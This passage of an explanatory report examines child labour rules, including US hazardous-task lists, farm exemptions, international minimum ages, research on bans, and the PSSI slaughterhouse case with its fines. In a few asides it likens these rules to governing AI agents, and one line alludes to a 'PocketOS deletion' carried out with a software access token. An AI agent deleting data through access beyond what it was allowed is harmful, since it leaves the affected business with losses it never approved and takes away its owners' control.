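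The regulation also contains a form of promotion based on training rather than age. A student-learner who completes the training and graduates from high school may work in that occupation before turning 18. The Department can withdraw the exemption in an individual case if it finds that the employer has not taken reasonable precautions.

It is hard to explain why only some of the orders exempt trainees. Trainees may work on roofs or in deep trenches, but no apprenticeship lets a 17-year-old operate a forklift or a large dough mixer. If close supervision makes roofing acceptable, it should probably make operating a dough mixer acceptable too. The Department wrote the orders over 24 years, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

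The supervision required differs between exemptions. One that Congress passed in 2004 lets certain teenagers who have lawfully left school after eighth grade work in places such as sawmills and furniture shops, but they may not operate the woodworking machines. An adult relative or a member of the same religious sect must watch them, and the regulation requires this supervision to be "close, direct, constant, and uninterrupted". A journeyman who checks an apprentice's work every few minutes might satisfy the rule for apprentices but would fail this one.

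### How the lists change

The Secretary can add a task to the banned list only after finding it particularly hazardous for 16- and 17-year-olds or detrimental to their health or well-being. The Department collects evidence on injuries, drafts a proposal and sends it to the White House budget office for review. It then publishes the proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Congress can bypass this process by passing a statute, as it did for balers and driving. The Department can also decide not to enforce part of an order, as it did for patient lifts.

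The most thorough review of the evidence began in 1998, when the Department paid NIOSH to compare the orders with research on workplace hazards. In its 2002 report, NIOSH made 35 recommendations about the existing non-farm orders and proposed 17 new orders, on subjects including commercial fishing, construction and refuse collection.

The Department of Labor acted slowly on these recommendations. Its first final rule, *Child Labor Regulations, Orders and Statements of Interpretation* (2004), dealt with only a few of them. The Department addressed most of the others only in a 2007 proposal and a second final rule, *Child Labor Regulations, Orders and Statements of Interpretation* (2010). The second rule came eight years after the NIOSH report and twelve after the review began. None of the 17 new orders that NIOSH proposed has taken effect.

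Earlier revisions were no quicker. The 2004 rule lists a proposal in 1982, a final rule in 1991, two proposals in 1994, a final rule in 1995 and another proposal in 1999. The Department gives good reasons for reviewing the lists, such as new technology and new kinds of business, but these change much faster than the lists do. A permission schedule for AI agents that went sixteen years without revision would be useless, because both the tools and the agents can change within months.

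### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The task lists and hours limits of 2010 were still in force in late 2026, although the Department had twice begun work on changes.

The Department of Labor had sent a draft rule on child labour to the White House for review by June 2025, according to Cardman's *DOL Is Getting Ready to Drop New Rules* (2025). It withdrew the draft on September 25. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Ditches Proposal to Change Child Labor Hours* (2025) reported that the rule would have changed the hours minors can work and the industries open to them, but the Department never published the details.

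A narrower plan appeared in July 2026. The National Law Review's *DOL's Wage and Hour Division Includes 8 Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the Department's agenda included a planned rule on working hours for 14- and 15-year-olds, with a target date of September. The entry did not specify the new hours. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the rule would probably be the first major deregulation in this area in decades, according to Fisher Phillips' *Jay Glunt Discusses DOL's Potential Changes to Teen Worker Rules* (2026). The Department had apparently not published a proposal by late November.

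A bill in Congress, the *Children Harmed in Life-Threatening or Dangerous (CHILD) Labor Act of 2026*, would instead tighten the rules. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Murray (2026), it would extend the definition of oppressive child labour to more industries and occupations. The Secretary of Labor would have 180 days to issue new regulations on hazardous work, and would then have to review them at least once a year. Annual review would be a very large change for a system that has often gone a decade between revisions, but each review would have to rely on injury data that the government has partly stopped collecting.

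### Do the listed tasks injure young workers?

The public health researcher Monforton (2018) summarises the most direct evidence, a study by Rauscher, Myers and Miller of 406 workers under 18 who died on the job between 2001 and 2012. Child labour rules covered the task in 233 of these deaths, and in 43% of those 233 the employer had broken at least one rule. The researchers therefore identified violations in about 100 deaths, a quarter of the total.

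Monforton uses the figures to argue against loosening the rules, and they do show that children die doing banned work. They also suggest that full compliance would have prevented at most a quarter of the deaths. But the total includes farm deaths, and the rules don't cover many farm jobs. *Working Children* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that most work-related deaths of children occur in agriculture.

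Death counts cannot settle whether the lists contain the right tasks, because no one knows how many hours minors spend on each task. With a quarter of the deaths, illegal work would be about six times as deadly per hour as other work if it made up 5% of the hours that minors worked, but no deadlier if it made up 25%. An effective ban also reduces deaths from the task it covers, so a low count does not show that the task is safe. Few 16-year-olds die in coal mines, largely because the law keeps nearly all of them out.

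Most nonfatal injuries seem to happen in ordinary jobs. The Department of Labor cites a NIOSH estimate of 160,000 injuries to working children a year, about 54,800 of them needing emergency treatment. In Maine, employers have reported more than 210 injuries to minors in each of the last eight years, most of them in hotels and restaurants. That industry also accounted for about 42% of the work permit applications the Maine Department of Labor received in 2024, though the permits cover only minors under 16. The injury figures reflect where teenagers work as well as how dangerous the work is.

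Better injury data would help, but GAO's *Child Labor* (2026) found that one Department of Labor survey and two other federal datasets with information on children's injuries ended between 2015 and 2023. The Department also changed its method of collecting injury data, so figures since 2021 are not comparable with earlier ones. For some deaths, it does not publish the cause or the industry.

The trend in deaths is also uncertain. Reid Maki, a campaigner against child labour, told The Week in 2018 that deaths had fallen from about 70 a year to 20 or fewer over two decades. The Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* reports that the rate of young worker deaths nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. With an average of 20 deaths a year, chance alone could easily produce 13 in one year and 25 in another, so comparing two years gives weak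 evidence of a lasting rise.

The list of banned tasks still omits several dangerous kinds of work. A 16-year-old may work on a commercial fishing boat, or on a high scaffold if it is not next to a roof. They may also work in a seafood plant that uses powered cutting machines, because the order on meat processing does not apply there. No order prevents a shop from leaving a 16-year-old alone at the till at midnight, when the main danger is robbery.

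Grain storage is another gap. Safety+Health's *Proposed rule aims to protect young farm workers* reported that in 2011 the Department proposed to bar everyone under 18 from working at country grain elevators, grain bins, silos, feed lots and stockyards. The Department withdrew the proposal in 2012, along with the changes to farm rules in the same document.

The order on driving treats it as dangerous mainly on public roads, and 16-year-olds may drive on most private property. In the summer of 2026, a 17-year-old at an adventure park in Maryland fell off the tractor he was driving and it ran over him. Goodman reports that a helicopter took him to a trauma unit. The job was probably legal unless the tractor had a loader or other hoisting equipment attached.

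## Work below the general minimum age: light work, farm work and parental consent

Most countries that set a general minimum age for work also let some younger children work, usually in easy jobs, on stage or in a family business. Depending on the country and the job, a ministry, a licensing office or the child's own parent may decide which of this work is acceptable.

The main treaty on the subject is the *Minimum Age Convention, 1973* (Convention 138). The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted it to replace ten older treaties that each covered one sector, such as fishing or underground work. By mid-2023, 176 countries had ratified it, but the United States had not.

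### The ages in Convention 138

| Kind of work | Usual minimum age | Minimum open to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Work in general | 15, or the end of compulsory schooling if later | 14 |
| Light work | 13 | 12 |
| Hazardous work | 18 | 18 |
| Hazardous work with full protection and training | 16 | 16 |
| Artistic performances, with an individual permit | None | None |

A country declares its general minimum age when it ratifies. Countries with poorly developed economies and schools may set it at 14, and about a third of the ratifying countries have declared that age.

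A poor country may therefore set lower ages for general and light work, but not for hazardous work. A government may also exclude kinds of work that are especially difficult to regulate, but not hazardous work. This seems right, because a poor family may need a child's wage more than a rich one does, but a machine is equally dangerous to both families' children.

Countries that choose a minimum age of 14 must state in their regular reports to the ILO that the reason for it still applies, or give a date when they will stop using the lower age. A company that loosens an AI agent's limits because it is short of human reviewers could similarly require someone to justify the exception again every few months.

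Governments may allow hazardous work from age 16 only after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. The young workers must be fully protected and must have received specific instruction or vocational training in that branch of work.

Light work must be unlikely to harm the child's health or development, and it must not interfere with school attendance or the child's ability to benefit from lessons. These requirements are a standard, in the sense legal scholars use, and an employer could argue at length about whether a particular job meets them. The convention therefore requires each government to list the permitted activities and set the hours and conditions.

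### Light work in the European Union

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 94/33/EC* (1994) requires member states to prohibit work by "children", meaning anyone who is under 15 or still in compulsory full-time schooling. States may make an exception for light work from age 14. They may also allow light work at 13, but only for a limited number of hours a week and in categories of work that national law specifies.

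| Schoolchild's age | Most hours in term time | Most hours in holidays of a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | 2 on a school day, 7 on other days, 12 a week | 7 a day, 35 a week |
| 15 or over | 2 on a school day, 8 on other days, 12 a week | 8 a day, 40 a week |

A European 14-year-old who works for two hours after school each weekday may work only two more hours that weekend. An American of the same age in a non-farm job could work 18 hours that week. The European child may not work between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. and must have 14 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. If the child has two employers, the hours worked for both are added together, as they were for British mill children after 1833.

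The directive also requires employers to assess the hazards before a young person starts work, and again whenever working conditions change significantly. They must consider the layout of the workplace, the equipment, any exposure to harmful substances, the organisation of the work and the young person's training. This partly makes up for the fact that fixed task lists cannot describe every workplace. But the employer who carries out the assessment also has an interest in getting the work done.

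States may exempt some family businesses from the directive, but only for occasional or short-term work that is not harmful, damaging or dangerous to young people. Such an exemption might allow an innkeeper's daughter to help lay tables during a busy week, but it could not cover regular work with dangerous machinery.

### Permits for child performers

Both Convention 138 and the directive allow children of any age to perform with official permission, possibly because a film about a six-year-old usually needs a six-year-old actor, whereas an adult can replace a child in most other jobs. Under the convention, a permit must limit the child's hours and set the conditions of work. The directive covers cultural, artistic, sports and advertising work and requires authorisation in each case before the child starts. For children aged 13 or over, a state may replace these individual decisions with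 general rules.

An individual permit lets an official consider one child and one production. The official can ask how late the filming will run, who will look after the child and when lessons will take place. Few children perform professionally, so governments can decide each case separately.

Neither the convention nor the directive makes a parent's consent a condition of work. The directive requires employers to tell a child's legal representatives about possible risks, but permission has to come from the state. American farm law relies much more on parents.

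### Farm work in the United States

Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the conditions for a farm job depend on the child's age and on who the employer is:

| Child | What the law requires for a farm job | When the child may work | Hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, under 12 | A parent's consent, and a small farm exempt from the federal minimum wage | Outside school hours | No |
| Hired, 12 or 13 | A parent's written consent, or a parent employed on the same farm | Outside school hours | No |
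| Hired, 14 or 15 | No consent | Outside school hours | Some, after training |
| Hired, 16 or 17 | No consent | Any time | Yes |
| Any age, on a parent's own farm | The parent must be the only employer | Any time | Yes |

Federal law sets no maximum hours for any of these children. Human Rights Watch (2018) points out that a 12-year-old with a parent's permission can work unlimited hours outside school on a farm of any size. In the summer holidays, that child could pick vegetables for 70 hours a week, while a 15-year-old working in a shop is limited to 40. Human Rights Watch has interviewed hundreds of child farmworkers, who described long days in extreme heat, heavy machinery and climbing to dangerous heights without protection. Those on tobacco farms also risked exposure to nicotine.

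The Congressional Research Service describes 11 categories of hazardous farm tasks, which are prohibited only for children under 16. Off the farm, a worker must be 18 to drive a forklift or use a power-driven circular saw, but a farm can hire a 16-year-old to do either. A 14-year-old office worker may not use a ladder at all. The farm list prohibits ladder work only above 20 feet, so a 12-year-old with a parent's consent could legally pick fruit from a ladder at 19 feet.

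Tradition and the need for seasonal labour may explain the lower ages, but they do not reduce the danger of operating a forklift. Convention 138 would allow hazardous work at 16 only with training and full protection, but American farm law requires neither at that age.

### One tractor and three young drivers

The federal list treats driving a tractor of more than 20 horsepower, measured at the power take-off (the shaft that drives attached machinery), as hazardous for a child under 16. This includes driving a 60-horsepower tractor.

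A 15-year-old hired by a farmer may not drive a tractor or connect a plough to it without a training exemption. Student-learners on an approved vocational course and graduates of certain tractor-safety programs can qualify for one.

The farmer then hires a 16-year-old who has never sat on a tractor. The teenager may start driving one immediately, because federal child labour law requires no course, certificate or adult supervision at that age. The farm can also employ the 16-year-old during school hours.

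A farmer's own 12-year-old may drive a tractor at any hour and without training, as long as the farmer is the child's only employer and owns or operates the farm. A neighbour who pays the same child to drive an identical tractor breaks the law.

The exemption has some basis. A parent who farms may have watched the child handle machinery for years and know better than any inspector could whether the child is careful, can reach the pedals and will stop when told. But the law does not require the parent to consider any of this or to stay within sight of the tractor. The exemption relies on the parent judging well, even during a harvest when the farm is short of drivers.

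The parental exemption is also much broader than the exemptions for training. Graduates of tractor and machinery programs can do some work in two of the 11 hazardous categories, and student-learners in six. A farmer's child can work in all 11, including applying the most toxic pesticides, entering a manure pit and handling dynamite. Outside farming, the hazard orders apply even when the employer is the child's parent, so a roofer cannot put a 15-year-old son to work on a roof.

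### The farm proposal of 2011

In September 2011 the Department of Labor proposed its first major revision of the farm list in about forty years. Besides the ban on grain-storage work, the plan would have barred hired children under 16 from tobacco work and from most power-driven machinery. Student-learners could still have driven tractors, but only ones with seat belts and rollover protection.

The Department also proposed to read the parental exemption more narrowly. Many family farms belong to a company or to several relatives, and their owners feared that their children would no longer qualify. The Department could not abolish the exemption, because Congress had written it into the statute, but it could influence which farms counted as a parent's. In February 2012 it promised to rewrite this part of the proposal.

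Despite this concession, the Department withdrew the whole plan in April 2012 and promised not to revive it while President Obama was in office. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, attributes the withdrawal to opposition in farming areas and confusion over whether family farms would be exempt. The Department might have done better to publish the list of dangerous tasks separately, because the list could have protected hired children without changing the rules for farmers' own children.

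A bill now before Congress takes roughly that approach. The Child Labor Coalition (2026), an American campaign network, says that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico reintroduced the Children's Act for Responsible Employment in Agriculture in October 2026, and that the bill would raise the basic age for farm work from 12 to 14 and the age for hazardous farm work from 16 to 18. It would not apply to children working on their own family's farm.

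### Farming's share of deaths

From 2003 to 2016, 452 children died at work in the United States, 237 of them (52%) in farm work. The Child Labor Coalition's *New GAO Report Raises Concern over the Health and Safety* cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that fewer than 5.5% of working children worked on farms. If these figures are taken at face value, farm work was about 19 times as deadly per child as other work.

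That ratio is probably too high because the employment survey misses many farm children. The Los Angeles Times' *452 children died on the job in the U.S* (2018) explains that the survey leaves out workers under 15 and many who work for their own households. A separate federal survey counted about 524,000 children working on farms in 2014. Compared with the roughly 2.8 million children who work nationwide, that figure implies that farm work is about six times as deadly. This rough estimate combines data from different years and doesn't account for hours worked, but even the lower ratio is hard to reconcile with a lower age for hazardous tasks on farms.

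More recent figures point the same way but are less precise. GAO's *As Violations of Child Labor Laws Climb*, published in September 2026, puts child deaths at work at about 24 a year over the last decade and says that many were in agriculture. Yet farming, forestry, fishing and hunting together account for only 730 of the roughly 38,600 injuries and illnesses it reports, or about 2%. A regulator who relied on injury counts alone would therefore prioritize restaurants over farms. Farms may look safe by that measure partly because the main federal injury survey leaves out those with fewer than 11 employees.

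About two-thirds of the children injured on farms were working on their own family's farm, the Los Angeles Times reported. Children from farm households appear to have made up a similar share of the workers, around 375,000 of the 524,000 children working on farms in 2014, or 72%. These figures do not show that family farms are more dangerous than others, but they give little evidence that a parent's supervision makes up for the rules lifted by the parental exemption. A better comparison would account for age and hours, since many of the family workers were under 14.

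### Do minimum ages keep children out of work?

These age limits matter only if they change what families and employers do. *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor and schooling* (Edmonds and Shrestha, 2012) looked for such an effect in household surveys from 59 mostly low-income countries. If governments enforced their limits, paid work should become noticeably more common once children reach the legal age. Edmonds and Shrestha found that age explained less than 1% of the variation in whether children did paid work, while characteristics shared by children in the same household explained 63%.

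The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 2% of children just below the legal age and 4% of those just above it do paid work. The law might then have halved paid work among the younger group, yet age would explain only about a third of 1% of the variation, because most children in both groups have no paid job. Part of the 63% may also be a statistical artifact, because in families with two children, differences between households would account for about half of the variation even if jobs were assigned at random. Still, the study provides no evidence that the limits strongly affect who works, and it suggests that a family's circumstances matter much more than whether a child has reached the legal age.

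A ban may increase child labour. India's Child Labour Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from certain occupations and industrial processes, but exempted farming and family workshops. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) uses national employment surveys from before and after the ban to compare children of the same age whose siblings fell on different sides of the age limit, so that the ban threatened some families' earnings more than others'. After the ban, children's wages fell relative to adults', and children in the more exposed families became more likely to work. This increase was concentrated among poor families.

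The economists' explanation is that employers who risk a fine for hiring children pay them less, and families who depend on the money then need more work from them. Suppose a family needs another 20 rupees a day, and a child earns it by working four hours at 5 rupees an hour. If the ban pushes the wage down to 4 rupees, the child has to work five hours, or a younger sister has to start working.

This result may not apply to other bans. The Indian ban covered only some jobs, so children could move to others, and inspectors rarely enforced it. A ban that raised adult wages enough, or came with payments to poor families, could reduce child labor.

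Brazil provides a cleaner test because it raised its general minimum age from 14 to 16 overnight in December 1998. Children who had turned 14 just before the change could still work legally, while those who turned 14 just after it could not. In contrast to the Indian result, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, found that the change reduced paid work among boys, mostly in informal jobs. But Bargain and Boutin (2021), in *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor*, found no overall effect from the same reform. On this evidence, a minimum age can reduce child labour somewhat, but governments should not expect much from one that they neither enforce nor combine with help for families.

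### Bolivia's lower limit

Bolivia tried legalising and regulating the work of younger children. Its general minimum age was 14, but many younger children worked anyway, and a union of working children campaigned against a stricter ban. In July 2014 the country adopted a code that kept 14 as the general minimum but let children work for themselves from age 10 and for an employer from 12. These younger children needed permission from a municipal child-protection office as well as from their parents, and the work could not endanger their health or schooling.

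Convention 138 might have allowed Bolivia to let 12-year-olds work for an employer, since the country had declared a general minimum age of 14 and could allow light work from 12. The convention did not allow self-employment at 10, because its only exception for children that young is for artistic performances. Bolivia's constitutional court struck down the lower ages in 2017, and the legislature restored the minimum age of 14 in December 2018.

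Supporters argued that a child who works illegally cannot complain to an inspector about unpaid wages or a dangerous job. Critics expected legal recognition to draw more children into work. *The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Children* (Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio, 2023) found that work among children under 14 fell after the law took effect, mainly where inspections were more likely. Employers and parents may have decided that the child's work did not justify the trouble of getting a permit and meeting its obligations. But the study found no good evidence that the law made the remaining work safer, so the law seems to have worked more like a better-enforced ban than a system of safe jobs.

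Companies face a similar choice with AI agents. If a company bans agents outright, its employees may use them on private accounts, where nobody keeps a log. Permitting limited use and logging it could then be safer than a ban, provided somebody checks the logs.

### When a parent's consent protects the child

A parent can judge some things better than any official, such as whether a particular 13-year-old tires easily, takes foolish risks or is falling behind at school. Parental consent is therefore most useful when the danger depends on the child and the parent can see it. A parent who visits a farm will notice that the fields have no shade, but probably not that the farmer sprayed them the day before with an odorless pesticide. A ban or an independent inspection protects the child better from hidden dangers like this.

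Consent also protects a child only if the parent can afford to refuse. The parents of Britain's factory children lied about their ages because the family needed the wages, and the poorest Indian families responded to lower child wages by having their children work more. Such a parent's signature shows mainly that the family needs money. The American rule for 12- and 13-year-olds has the same weakness, because a parent's job on the same farm can replace written consent. That parent may be able to watch the child, but may also fear losing the job for complaining about the heat. If the farm pays by the bucket and adds the child's buckets to the parent's total, the parent earns more when the child works longer.

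The conflict is sharpest on the parent's own farm, where one person is employer, supervisor and guardian. Farmers can underestimate the danger of a familiar machine, especially after driving it for twenty years without an accident, even though most surely care far more about their children than about a day's ploughing. Nobody else has to agree before the child starts the engine. Similarly, the user who approves an AI agent's action is often the person in the greatest hurry to finish the task.

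A law can limit the damage by keeping the employer responsible whatever the parent has agreed to, as American law does for non-farm work. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which three amusement parks in Ohio and New York let 14- and 15-year-olds work more than 40 hours a week. The operator argued that it was hard to monitor so many young employees. The courts rejected this excuse, and the appeals court said that an employer's responsibility "approaches strict liability". Parental consent would not have made the extra hours legal.

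Lawmakers can also reduce what the parent gains by agreeing. The parents of Jackie Coogan, a child star of the 1920s, spent most of the fortune he earned in films. California responded with a law in 1939, and the state now generally requires employers to put 15% of a child performer's gross earnings into a trust that the parents cannot draw on.

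## Packers Sanitation Services and the checking of workers' ages

Packers Sanitation Services Inc. (PSSI), a Wisconsin company with about 17,000 employees, cleaned slaughterhouses overnight for some of America's largest meat producers. In February 2023 it paid $1.5 million in penalties for employing at least 102 children, aged 13 to 17, at 13 plants in eight states. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *More than 100 children illegally employed in hazardous jobs, federal investigation finds* (2023), the children used caustic chemicals to clean brisket saws and head splitters, and at least three were injured. Seventy-five of them worked at three plants: 27 at JBS in Grand Island, Nebraska, 26 at Cargill in Dodge City, Kansas, and 22 at JBS in Worthington, Minnesota.

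The hazardous occupations order on meat processing bars everyone under 18 from nearly all work on the killing floor and from cleaning powered saws, slicers and grinders. Children under 16 could not legally work at night in any job, and a 13-year-old could not legally work for PSSI at all. A stricter age limit or a longer list of banned tasks would not have protected most of these children, because PSSI had apparently hired them as adults.

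### How investigators identified the children

The U.S. Department of Labor opened its investigation in August 2022 after a tip from a law enforcement agency. A 13-year-old cleaner at Grand Island had suffered a serious chemical burn. The Department's *Secretary of Labor's Brief in Support of Temporary Restraining Order* (2022) describes how investigators watched the plant at night and saw several workers who looked like minors. Britain's factory surgeons had to certify a child's age from little more than appearance. The Department used appearance only to decide where to look, and then subpoenaed records from the local schools.

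In October, investigators entered the Grand Island and Worthington plants with warrants during the night shift. PSSI's time clock photographed each worker's face, and the workers wore JBS badges with their pictures. Investigators compared these images with school photographs, and matched the addresses, phone numbers and emergency contacts on job applications with those in school files. They found that one former Worthington pupil had the same home address as a PSSI worker, then confirmed the match with the clock's photographs. Two others at Worthington said they used a different name at work.

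This method worked well but took a lot of labour. PSSI handed over 225 gigabytes of records for fifty plants, which the Department estimated at roughly 100 million pages, and each school district held its own files. By the first court filing, in November 2022, investigators had identified 31 children at three plants.

The Department also accused PSSI's managers of obstruction. One supervisor sat across from an investigator during a confidential interview with a minor, and another deleted messages from a phone used for work. When an investigator asked to interview a young-looking worker at Grand Island, managers said PSSI employed nobody by that name. The company's records later showed a 16-year-old by that name assigned to the killing floor.

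### What PSSI could have known

PSSI claimed that children could have got jobs only "through deliberate identity theft or fraud at a local plant", according to Funk (2023) in *A slaughterhouse cleaning company that used more than 100 children as workers*. The company ran new employees' details through E-Verify, a federal system that compares them with government records to check the right to work. In court filings, it blamed "rogue individuals" who had false papers with Social Security numbers that had passed this check, according to *The federal government is investigating the possible human trafficking of children*.

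E-Verify can confirm that an identity is real and belongs to someone allowed to work, but it cannot reliably tell whether the applicant is that person. Boing Boing's *60 Minutes investigates child hiring practices at slaughterhouse cleaning company* (2023) quotes the CBS program's report that employers had known for nearly thirty years that the system fails when an applicant uses a bought, borrowed or stolen ID. Software access tokens have the same weakness, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

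Many of the children probably got through the hiring process by identity fraud, but that does not explain why they stayed. The Department found that PSSI's own systems had flagged some workers as minors and that the company ignored the flags. In a spot check of personnel files, investigators found an employee with a listed age of 129. When PSSI rehired one worker at 18, the new application listed an earlier job on the same killing floor, held at 16. Supervisors at Grand Island checked each worker's protective equipment twenty times a shift, so they had many chances to notice a 14-year-old. A pupil who worked at a turkey plant in Marshall, Minnesota, told investigators that "everyone knew".

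The company ignored its own flags, and the managers' partial excuses don't explain why. Goggles, hard hats and steam made workers' faces harder to see, and federal law forbids employers to demand extra proof of the right to work because someone looks or sounds foreign.

Government inspectors missed the children too. Scripps News' *A city's not-so-secret child labor problem* counted 22 inspections of the Grand Island plant in a decade. The inspectors found 16 violations, such as unsafe wiring, but none for child labour, although PSSI had employed minors there since at least 2019. A JBS employee told the reporters that inspectors would have seen the children if they had come during the overnight cleaning. Companies that test an AI agent only on its daytime workload, with staff watching, could miss problems in the same way.

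### Age certificates

PSSI could have asked workers for age certificates, official documents that American law lets employers rely on as proof that a worker is old enough for a particular job. Under eCFR's *Certificates of Age*, the federal government accepts certificates or work permits from 41 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Alaska and Guam use birth or baptism records instead, and in the remaining states an officer authorised by the Department of Labor can issue a federal certificate.

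The issuing officer must ask for the best available evidence of age. A birth certificate comes first, followed by a baptism record, an entry in a family Bible, or another document at least a year old, such as a passport or life-insurance policy. If none of these exists, the officer can accept a school record with a parent's sworn statement and a form of the old factory surgeon's examination, in which a doctor gives an opinion of the child's physical age, including height and weight.

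An employer with a valid certificate on file has not broken the federal child labour rules even if the worker turns out to be too young. The protection ends when officials revoke the certificate and notify the employer. Passing E-Verify does not give the same protection. An employer also cannot easily plead an honest mistake. In a 1945 case that the Department cited against PSSI, a federal appeals court held that corporations "must be held strictly accountable" for child labour violations, and rejected the idea that a few children might go unnoticed at a plant with about 450 employees.

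Federal law does not require employers to obtain these certificates, but the regulation advises them to do so whenever a worker claims to be only one or two years over the minimum age, which in a slaughterhouse means 19 or 20. The advice also covers workers who claim to be older but do not look it, such as the worker at Worthington who told investigators he was 22.

| Check | What it establishes | Would it stop a 15-year-old with an adult cousin's papers? |
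|---|---|---|
| E-Verify | The identity is real and carries the right to work | Probably not |
| Age certificate | An official has seen evidence of a date of birth | Only if the official realises the evidence belongs to someone else |
| PSSI's face-scanning clock | The same person clocks in each night | No |
| Comparison with school records | The worker's real name, age and family | Usually, if the child has attended a local school |

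An official with no shifts to fill is likely to check more carefully than a hiring manager. But the certificate requires the minor's signature, not a photograph, so a child could still borrow an older relative's birth certificate, much as a girl in the 1830s could send her sister to the surgeon. The legal protection also gives an employer who holds a certificate less reason to keep checking. The protection would be safer if it depended on the employer acting on later warnings, such as the flags in PSSI's own system.

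### Consequences for PSSI and its clients

A federal court approved a settlement in December 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Court enters permanent injunction against food sanitation contractor* (2022), PSSI had to hire an outside specialist to train its managers every quarter and make unannounced visits to at least six plants a quarter for three years. PSSI cleaned more than 400 plants, so the minimum of 72 visits would reach fewer than one in five. The company also hired a former Labor Department official to make monthly unannounced checks and a former border officer to teach managers how to spot identity theft.

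These measures did not reach every child. NBC News' *A 16-Year-Old Says He's Still Cleaning a Kansas Slaughterhouse* describes a boy who was still working for PSSI months after the fine and had suffered a severe chemical burn. The company asked NBC to reveal his identity so that it could fire him immediately. Children who expect to be fired have good reason to hide from inspectors, and several children at Grand Island denied to a local support group that they worked at the plant.

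PSSI's clients reacted more strongly. Cargill cancelled all 14 of its contracts, while Tyson and JBS ended theirs at several plants. PSSI changed its name to Fortrex in January 2025, but another client dropped it that April, as Johnson (2025) reports in *Slaughterhouse cleaning crew that illegally hired minors loses Minnesota pork plant contract*. The Department had not alleged any wrongdoing at that client's plant.

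JBS, whose badges the children wore, was not a defendant in the 2022 court case (Food Safety News, *Nebraska's child labor case is settled without involving JBS beef plant*, 2022). It reached its own agreement with the government more than two years later. JBS promised $4 million to help affected people and communities, and agreed to conduct unannounced audits, train cleaning contractors and write a zero-tolerance policy into their contracts (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor secures agreement with JBS USA*, 2025). The agreement contained no finding that JBS itself had employed children.

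There are good reasons to hold the client responsible, since JBS controlled entry to the plant, chose the contractor and influenced what the contractor could afford to pay. If only the contractor is liable, a client can accept the cheapest bid without asking how the contractor will find its staff. Likewise, a business that buys an AI agent's services from another company should keep some responsibility for what the agent can access in the business's systems.

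### Fines and the gain from breaking the rule

The Department fined PSSI $15,138 for each child, the legal maximum. Unlike the penalties in Britain's 1833 Act, the total fine increased with the number of children, but it came to only about $91 for each person PSSI employed.

PSSI's gain from employing the children is unknown, but both the profits and the penalties are known in a smaller case. In June 2024 a court ordered a meat processor near Los Angeles and its staffing agency to surrender $327,484 in profits from goods connected with illegal child labour and to pay $62,516 in penalties, according to a government release republished by the Child Labor Coalition. The profits were more than five times the penalties, so if the businesses had paid only the penalties, they would have kept about $265,000.

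A fine also has to make up for violations that nobody detects. Suppose a contractor gains $4,000 from each child it employs because it would have to pay adults more to work at night. A fine of $15,138 removes that gain only if the chance of being caught is above about 26%. If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is $757, and the fine would have to be $80,000 to match the gain. The true chance may well have been low, since Scripps News found no child labour violations in more than 200 earlier Labor Department cases involving PSSI.

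Later penalties were not consistently tougher. *Labor Department puts spotlight on slaughterhouses that use child labor* (Funk, 2025) reports that another cleaning company, QSI, agreed to pay $400,000 over 54 children at 13 plants, or about $7,400 a child. QSI disputed the Department's account. Across all industries in fiscal 2025, the Department assessed $37.2 million in fines over more than 5,200 illegally employed minors, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. That is roughly $7,150 a child, less than half the maximum.

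The maximum penalty is now $16,035, or $72,876 for a violation that causes death or serious injury. It normally rises with inflation, but it did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in federal funding interrupted the collection of price data. The bill described in *CHILD Labor Act One Pager 2026* (Office of Senator Murray, 2026) would update the penalties and extend responsibility to companies across a supply chain.

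Higher fines would help, but they could also give employers a stronger reason to hide violations. Making employers surrender their profits from violations avoids the need to guess the right fine in advance, but without an added penalty it leaves them no worse off than before. Losing contracts because of the publicity probably hurt PSSI more than the fine did.

### Violations since 2015

Most child labour violations are much less serious than PSSI's. The Department of Labor found nearly 45,000 over the past decade, and GAO reports that most involved scheduling children to work too long or too late, often at restaurants, hotels and grocery stores. A manager who keeps a 15-year-old at the till until 8 p.m. in March usually knows the worker's age, so a better identity check would not help.

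Annual violations have generally risen since 2015, perhaps because employers break the rules more often or because investigators look harder. *Protecting Children Act Fact Sheet*, from Democrats on a House committee, claims that staff hours spent on child labour enforcement fell every year after fiscal 2017. If so, greater effort cannot explain the whole increase, though better targeting might explain part of it.

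Choosing which employers to investigate is difficult, however. Some investigators told GAO that the data the Department recommended for finding serious violations did not lead them to violators, and the Department has no systematic process for finding better sources. The loss of several injury datasets makes choosing employers harder. The Department also publishes little about whether it cited employers for violations connected with children's deaths, so outsiders can't easily judge whether investigators are choosing the right employers.

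GAO found that the Department ended its interagency task force on child labour in 2025, although it still works with other agencies. The PSSI investigation shows why such cooperation is useful. The Department began investigating only after another agency contacted it, and police, child-welfare officials and schools each held part of the evidence about the children at Grand Island.

The Economic Policy Institute reports that the Department uncovered more child labour cases in fiscal 2025, which began under the Biden administration, than in any year since the Great Recession. But the Department issued news releases about only three enforcement actions between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with 26 in the last year of the Biden administration. The Institute treats this drop as a sign of weaker enforcement, though a count of news releases is a poor measure of investigators' work. Still,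 if bad publicity was PSSI's heaviest punishment, publicising fewer cases will do less to deter other employers.

### States move in opposite directions on permits

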